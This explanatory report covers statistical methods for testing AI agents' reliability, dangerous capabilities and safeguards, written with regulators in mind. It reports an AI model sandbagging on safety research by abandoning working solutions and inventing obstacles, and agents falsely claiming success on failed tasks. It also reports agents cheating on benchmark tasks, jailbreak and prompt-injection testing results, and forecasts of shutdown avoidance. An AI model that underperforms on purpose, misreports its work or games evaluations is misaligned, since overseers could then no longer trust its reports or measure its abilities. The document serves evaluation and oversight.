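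Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time *t*₀. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), so a clean record gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length. After three million clean trials, the service above would have a 3 in 13 chance (23%) of getting through its first day without a failure.

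AI developers can run tests quickly and in parallel. Three million trials would cost $30,000 if each were a short question costing one cent, but $15 million if each were a long agent task costing $5. The developer also has to determine whether each result is a failure. If a person took five minutes per result, checking them all would take 250,000 hours, or about a year's work for 125 people. An automatic judge would be cheaper, but if it missed half of all failures at random, the developer would need twice as many trials. If it always missed one kind of failure, more trials wouldn't reveal that kind.

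### What older industries learned

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. That limit is ten times stricter than aviation's usual limit of one in a billion per hour. One copy that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would still take 114 years.

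The two NASA researchers also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug and projecting the improvement forward. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing, because a bug that rarely causes a failure is hard to find.

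Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total time testers had run the system grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A developer's good record can't supply the missing evidence either. For an observer with no prior opinion of the developer's methods, the chance of another success after *n* in a row is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After eight safe models, the ninth therefore has a 90% chance of being safe.

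*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

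The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, and their developer wanted an 80% chance of proving that they are safer, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles. That would take 500 years and kill about 99 people. If the cars were only 5% safer, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

Statistical proof is practical for common failures. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, which would take about a month. A regulator of AI agents could demand similar proof about failed tasks or wrong answers. But it could not calculate the rate of disasters from those results without knowing how often a small failure becomes a large one.

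Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives few inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to demonstrate the same very low failure rate in 16 days. This might help with an AI system that makes a few important decisions a year, provided that testers could simulate those decisions realistically. It doesn't help with a popular chatbot, because users give it tasks about as fast as its developer can generate tests.

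Aviation regulators get around these limits by judging software on how the manufacturer developed it, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient proof of such low failure rates. British nuclear guidelines of the time instead barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have separate protection. The British approach looks more useful for AI, because 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of 1 in 10,000. The developer would have to provide any further protection outside the model.

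### Where the assumptions fail for AI models

The 3/*p* rule assumes that trials are independent, that test tasks resemble real ones in kind and frequency, and that the system doesn't change. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that the older theory of software reliability still applies to language models, but that these conditions are much harder to meet.

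Test results are not independent when many tasks are variations on a few. A developer might write 100 tasks and reword each one 30 times. If the model passes all 3,000, it seems to fail less than once in 1,000 tasks. But if it always passes or fails all 30 versions of a task together, the developer has really run only 100 trials, which support a claim that it fails less than about 3 times in 100. If the results for different versions are only partly correlated, the failure rate the test can rule out lies between these two figures.

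Using one copy of a model to check another's work may add little reliability. If each copy misses 1 error in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 in a million. But copies of one model share flaws, so they tend to fail on the same inputs, and both could miss close to 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams fail together more often than chance predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for every team.

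Shared flaws also cause failures to cluster. An average of ten failures a day over a year could mean ten every day, or none for 364 days and 3,650 on the day a web page that misleads the model becomes popular.

A model's accuracy in real use can differ greatly from its test score if the tasks are different. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were 90% like the first set and 10% like the second would get right answers about 87% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them about 59% of the time. In another study that Zhao cites, changing only the format of the prompts changed an older Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

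Developers often test hard or suspicious cases to find faults. This is good engineering, but the share of such cases that a model fails is not its failure rate in ordinary work. Testers can correct for this if they know how common each kind of task is. For example, suppose that 1% of an agent's tasks involve deleting files, and that it cannot delete anything during the other 99%. Then 3,000 clean trials on deletion tasks show that it wrongly deletes files in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all its tasks. Testing tasks at random would take 100 times as many trials. The saving depends on strict permissions that make the other 99% harmless, so developers can prove more about an agent when they control what it may do.

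Attackers break the same assumption on purpose. A model might refuse 999,999 of every million randomly worded requests for help with a pathogen, but an attacker who finds the one wording that works can use it every time and share it with others. Zhao treats security as a separate claim that needs its own threat analysis.

A test result applies only to the version tested. For a language model service, the version includes the weights, the developer's standing instructions, the filters and the documents the model can search. A developer that changes any of these has to test again or give reasons to think that the new version is no worse. This applies even to changes meant to fix a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do.

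### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses such knowledge as a starting belief and updates it with test results. But when failures are very rare, the starting belief can determine the answer, and an assessor may choose a mathematically convenient one without realising how optimistic it is. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for only a limited belief and assume the worst about everything it leaves open.

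In their main example, an assessor is 90% confident before road tests that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The worst case for the other 10% is that the car is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a safe one. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the odds must rise by a factor of about 2.1. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds by roughly *e*^(*pn*), where *p* is the human fatality rate per mile. The assessor therefore needs about 0.75/*p* miles, or 69 million, which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

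An assessor who starts 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171. That takes a little over 5/*p* failure-free miles, or 476 million. For an AI model with a limit of one failure per million tasks, the same two starting beliefs would require about 750,000 and 5.2 million trials without a failure.

A developer needs good evidence from before the test to benefit from this method. For cars, confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the vehicle and that engineers can check by conventional means. For an AI agent, it could come from ordinary software that prevents the agent from deleting files without a person's approval. It is much harder to see what would justify 90% confidence that a model's own refusals are 100 times better than the limit. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal in the original belief, however long the test.

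Zhao and colleagues also calculated what happens after an update. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million, while one who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the first version needed. Failures also raise the mileage required. After 43 deaths, an assessor using this method needs 79 billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, about 16 times Kalra and Paddock's figure for a similar claim.

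A regulator can use this approach to find out how much a test adds to what the developer already had reason to believe. The regulator would have to make the developer state that belief before the test and defend it. If the regulator accepted a starting confidence of 90% without support, most of the proof would rest on that assumption.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures normally counts every success the same, although some may have been close to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those near misses to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, then use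 the ten highest values to project how much higher the maximum will be when users ask many more questions.

The projection relies on the highest risks rising in a regular pattern as the number of questions grows. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. Asking each of the 1,000 test questions once would probably have produced no harmful answers.

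Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and they measured the probability of a particular harmful answer from two Claude models and from the versions of both before their final training. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Over all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution was too low 72% of the time.

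Measuring the probability of one fixed answer takes little compute but misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown under different standing instructions, but only in multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to those may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

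These results are impressive for such small samples, but the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but did not test this. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and left out attackers who learn from each refusal. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret phrase might show no near misses in ordinary tests.

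A high forecast would still give a regulator good grounds to demand a fix before release, because the danger could appear within days of normal use. A low forecast is weaker evidence of safety, because it could be too low by a factor of ten even under the experiment's conditions, and by more if users behave differently from the testers.

### What a test score measures

A NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) addresses the more basic question of how well a model's score on a benchmark, or set of test questions, predicts its performance on other questions. NIST's online summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on those exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample. Two models can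 therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to show that either is better in general.

If a developer asks the same 200 questions 100 times each, it has 20,000 answers but only 200 different questions. The repeats show how consistent the model is on those questions, but little about questions the benchmark leaves out.

The researchers used a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI model. Across 22 language models and three benchmarks, it often gave more precise estimates than simple averages. It also separated errors that recur on the same questions from errors that vary between attempts. One group of models scored about 83% both on reading tables and on spotting logical fallacies. The models tended to get the same table question right or wrong each time, but their answers to the same fallacy question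 varied more. A user could learn to avoid the table questions that a model always gets wrong, but would have more trouble predicting the less consistent errors on fallacies.

A regulator could use these methods to check whether one model is really more accurate than another, and to reject a developer's claim that rests on too few distinct questions. But the methods deal with average accuracy, so they don't make it easier to prove that a failure nobody has seen is rarer than one in a million. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduces draft guidance, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Until they do, a regulator can't assume that two developers who report failure rates counted the same thing.

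## Repeated trials of how reliably AI agents work

Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million takes millions of trials. Today's agents fail at ordinary work far more often than that, so running each task a few times is enough to reveal whether an agent gets it right consistently.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report average success. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats average success as a measure of capability and the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run as a measure of reliability. Researchers call that share pass^*k*, where *k* is the number of runs. It differs from the similarly written pass@*k*, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once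 in *k* runs.

For this agent, pass^8 is 43% and pass@8 is almost exactly 100%, so its developer could truthfully advertise either figure. A customer who needs every booking to be right should look at pass^*k*. Pass@*k* is more useful for judging whether an attacker could misuse the model, because one success may be enough.

An average also hides how failures are spread across tasks. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, but the second agent's pass^8 is also 90%, while the first agent's is much lower. Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every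 time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Small error rates compound over long tasks, as in the example of the 20-step cyberattack. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete only 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. To complete 90% of them without a mistake, it could make only about one mistake per 950 steps. But agents can often notice and repair their mistakes. If the 99% agent repaired nine out of ten, it would finish about 90% of its 100-step tasks. Testers therefore need to run whole tasks, because multiplying the results for single steps could badly underestimate how often an agent that recovers well will succeed.

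### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, a customer service agent for an airline has to change bookings and pay refunds according to the company's rules. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

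They divided reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency.** They ran each task five times and compared the results, the steps the agent took and the cost.
- **Robustness.** They reworded each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. They also made tools time out or return errors, at a fault rate of 20%, and changed data formats, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM".
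- **Predictability.** After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and compared its answer with the result.
- **Safety.** They had another model, GPT-4o, search the records for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and grade the severity of the errors.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well but reworded requests less well, especially on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

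The result for overall reliability depends partly on how the researchers calculated it. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, even though the agent has become more useful. The scores for tool faults and format changes had little room to rise, because most models were already close to the maximum. A regulator would do better to use pass^*k*, which gives no credit for failing consistently. The study still provides good evidence that agents which solve more tasks don't necessarily solve them every time.

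Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, and so would need no separate reliability test, but they point out that current models are far from that accuracy. An agent that is equally good at every task would need to succeed 99.4% of the time to complete 95% of tasks on all eight runs.

### Results for newer models

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated runs of several late-2026 models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. The study had five runs per task and left out runs that failed because of problems with the test equipment. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of tasks that an agent passed on its first run but failed on a later one.

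| Model | Tasks passed on the first run | Tasks passed on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 (65%) | 22 (33%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 (56%) | 26 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 (52%) | 22 (33%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 (29%) | 8 (12%) |

Fable 5.1 passed more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol on the first of five runs, but it passed fewer tasks all five times. Of the 43 tasks it passed on the first run, it failed 21 at least once in the next four runs. An agent with an 85% chance of passing each of those tasks on any given run would fail about as many. The runs came from a public leaderboard, so some of the differences may be due to the software that each entrant built around the model.

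Five runs give only a rough measure of consistency. On a different benchmark of professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds with the same configuration. Its results varied between runs on 25% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from the same set in the other. A regulator relying on only one round could easily have misjudged the model's consistency.

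The researchers also compared what agents reported with what they had done. Out of 97 professional tasks, Claude Opus 5 reported success on 17 that it had failed, and Sonnet 4.6 did so on 55, though about half of Sonnet's false reports were milder overstatements. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 21 of the tasks, but for 10 of those the researchers found no sign that it had worked out the answer.

An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions in data analysis, 11 of 13 agents failed to get even one task in the "divert" category fully right on all three attempts. They tended to make the same errors each time, so rerunning them would not have helped.

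### Time horizons

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

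Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026. The newest models with both horizons date from the spring. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
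| GPT-5.4 (March) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

A regulator has to decide which success rate matters for each use. A 50% success rate may already be worrying for a cyberattack that someone can try repeatedly, while even 80% would be far too low for unsupervised work in a hospital. The choice can also change how models rank. Opus 4.6 has a longer 50% horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap.

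METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. If the early Mythos Preview's curve kept its shape, its 99% horizon would be between three and four minutes. This figure is only a rough illustration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from two to 30 minutes, so a smooth curve may be badly wrong for short tasks.

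Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert reports that only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change how fast they are growing.

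Cheating can distort the figures even more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its 50% horizon was about 11 hours with runs that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A regulator would have to decide before the test how to score such runs, and should normally count them as failures.

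METR updated its tests in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

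Real work also seems harder than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures human time using contractors, and someone who knows a project may work up to ten times faster. But that doesn't explain the whole gap, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a time horizon measured on a benchmark applies to a company's own work.

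### Finished work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether an agent can deliver a complete piece of paid work. The Decoder reports that the index contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields including software, architecture, data analysis and video animation. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

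The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. At that pace, a regulator's test results could be out of date within months. The index is harder to dismiss than a test of short puzzles because it uses work that customers had paid for.

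A score of 41.3% still means that the agent fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and the index does not measure how much harm those failures would cause. An ugly floor plan and one that omits a fire exit would both count as failures. The evaluators judge only the finished product, so a good animation would pass even if the agent had deleted the client's other files while making it. The score is also an average over projects, so it does not show whether the agent would succeed at the same project again.

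### A test that a regulator could require

Rabanser and colleagues' design could serve as the basis for a standard test with seven parts.

1. **Fixed operating conditions.** The developer specifies the model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions, filters and types of task. Testers draw a fresh set of tasks from those types and keep it secret, so that nobody can train the agent on them.
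2. **Repeated runs.** The agent attempts, for example, 300 different tasks eight times each. The testers report both average success and pass^8.
3. **Reworded inputs.** It attempts each task in five other wordings that mean the same thing, including some with typos.
4. **Tool faults.** It attempts each task five more times with faulty tools. Since most models already cope with timeouts and error messages, testers should add harder faults, such as a tool that reports success without having done anything.
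5. **Severity.** Testers define grades of harm in advance and count the failures in each grade separately. If a model does the grading, people check a sample of its decisions. They also inspect some of the successes for cheating.
6. **Confidence intervals.** The lower end of the interval has to meet the requirement. If an agent completes 240 of 300 tasks on every run, the 95% interval is about 75% to 84%. With 21 out of 26 tasks, nearly the same percentage, it is 62% to 91%.
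7. **Recognition of errors.** The agent rates its confidence after each task, and testers compare both the rating and its final report with the actual result.

This test takes 5,400 runs. At $5 each, the runs would cost $27,000, and one person would need about three months to check the results at five minutes each. That is a small expense for a frontier developer. The test would measure fairly common mistakes but could not rule out very rare disasters.

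Testers need two measures of whether an agent recognizes its errors. Calibration means that when the agent reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. Discrimination means that it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. They also found that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

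An imperfect agent can be much safer to use if it is good at telling which of its results are wrong. Suppose an agent fails 100 out of 1,000 tasks but flags 150 results as doubtful, including 90 of the failures. If people check everything it flags, 10 errors remain among the 850 unchecked results, or about 1.2%. The number of unnoticed failures may matter more to a hospital or bank than the total. False reports of success like those that Sediqin and colleagues found are therefore a serious fault, even in an agent with a high average score.

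### Whether results carry over to other tools and prompts

A developer could object that such a test measures only one software setup. A model works as an agent only inside a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and runs it step by step, and the developer's customers may use many different scaffolds. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce very different results. Results on one kind of work may also not apply to another. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but less consistent on Sediqin and colleagues' professional tasks.

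An agent's reliability can depend on its scaffold, instructions and permissions as well as its model, which is a good reason not to certify a model as reliable in general. The regulator can still use the test by attaching the result to the whole combination. If the developer sells that combination as a finished agent, its customers get what the testers examined. If it sells access to the model alone, it could publish results for several common scaffolds. Pass^8 scores of 80%, 79% and 81% would suggest that the scaffold makes little difference, while scores of 80%, 50% and 65% would give customers a reason to run their own tests.

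A company that changes the scaffold can repeat the test on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Suppose the number of tasks the agent completes on every run falls from 240 to 228 out of 300. If the agent got worse at 20 tasks and better at eight, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, even though the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses this method, called McNemar's test, to compare settings. The company would also know which 20 tasks to investigate before giving the new version to customers.

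## Tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and behaviour

Repeated trials of ordinary work show how often an agent makes mistakes, but not whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether its safeguards would stop that person, or whether the model would break rules without being asked to. Developers and government testers examine these questions with separate tests of capabilities, safeguards and behaviour.

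The tests also need different versions of the system. A capability test should use a model with few or no safeguards, because refusals hide what the model can do. This fits the 2023 executive order, which counted a model as dual-use even if customers could use it only with safeguards in place. A safeguard test has to include the protections in the version customers will use. A regulator that confuses the two versions could wrongly conclude that a well-guarded model lacks dangerous capabilities.

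### Testing for dangerous capabilities

In the cheapest capability tests, testers give the model a fixed set of tasks and a program checks the results. This method suits tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, because a program can detect whether the model has broken into a simulated computer.

Automatic tests quickly stop being informative. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could have managed. OpenAI also worried that the model had already seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

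The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the same problem with a much harder test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, did so on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI tested the model without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, so the result shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from it.

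Twelve successes in 12 attempts are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds at this task more than 78% of the time. Twelve failures would have proved much less, because they would have ruled out only success rates above 22%, and an attacker who breaks in one time in five is still dangerous.

Results like these can change who gets access to a model, as they did when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. The US government also now uses cyber scores to decide which models it asks to see early.

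Biological capabilities are harder to test because nobody can responsibly check a model's advice on pathogens by following it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that imitating malicious actors realistically may be too dangerous or unethical. Testers therefore ask specialists to question the model and judge its answers. These specialists are scarce, and some of the knowledge they need is closely guarded, so a developer may not employ any.

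Experts can also disagree about the same model. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that, among outside testers, Sequitur Research saw large improvements, SecureBio saw a mixture of gains and declines, and two leading experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the tests and deliberately underperformed. Another possible explanation is that the testers examined different skills. A regulator who received only one of these assessments would not know how much the result depended on the choice of tester.

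### Trials with people

The direct way to test whether people can do more with a model than without it is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to use either the model or only the internet. The difference in performance between the groups is often called uplift. An expert's opinion of the model's answers doesn't show whether there is any uplift.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet scored higher for accuracy than those who had only the internet, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

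Answering questions is easier than laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of practical virology tasks in a laboratory. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

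This was good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists within a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, who may be the more worrying users.

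Trials are also slow. Developers had already replaced the models Active Site tested by the time it published its results in February 2026, and they have replaced them several times since. A regulator could not realistically require a new trial of this size for every release. It could ask for one when cheaper tests show a large jump in ability, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute found that a worrying benchmark result may not hold up under more realistic conditions.

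### Why a low score proves little

A model can do badly on a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. AISI described even its Zero Energy results as showing the models' minimum capabilities, because it had seen novel behaviour that led it to think their true abilities were greater.

Refusals are the simplest cause of a misleading score. If a model answers 40 out of 100 biology questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses the other 35, its real ability could be anywhere from 40% to 75%. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests, which gives an upper limit. This is cautious, but it can make a model appear more dangerous merely because it refuses more.

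A model may also accept a task but perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's researchers noticed that, when helping with safety research, GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

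The cause might not be strategic. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the model may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. That would still make scores on tests of dangerous capabilities too low, because a test about pathogens or hacking looks at least as suspicious as safety research.

Before accepting a low score, a regulator should therefore ask how hard the testers tried. The testers should have used a version of the model that rarely refuses, given it the tools and time that a serious attacker would have, and tried several sets of instructions. They can also check whether more effort would raise the score. If doubling an agent's budget raises its score from 20% to 35%, the lower score reflected the budget as well as the model.

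Excluding runs in which a model cheated can leave no usable score. With those runs excluded, the confidence interval for METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It may well have been right, but a regulator should record such a conclusion as expert judgement rather than measurement.

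### Testing safeguards

Testers try to get past a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make the model give help it should refuse. They usually report either the share of attacks the safeguards stop or the effort a skilled attacker needs to get past them.

In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute called safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and the methods for testing them nascent. The best safeguards have since improved greatly. In December 2025, the UK's AISI reported that its experts had needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. But progress was uneven. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a widely known attack, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

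OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how developers now measure a model's resistance to attacks. A system card is a document published with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. One test uses a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models. Half come from a model that OpenAI did not use in training Astra, to check that Astra can also resist unfamiliar attacks. In another test, the attacker can read each answer and adapt. The attacker gets a set number of attempts, and Astra passes only if it resists them all.

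An attacker who can try many times is much more likely to succeed at least once than the success rate for a single attempt suggests. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 98% chance of getting through at least once at the old rate and a 19% chance at the new one. With 1,000 tries, the chance would be 88% even at the new rate. Real attackers can learn from each failure, which raises their chances above these figures, but a developer that spots repeated attacks can close the attackers' accounts.

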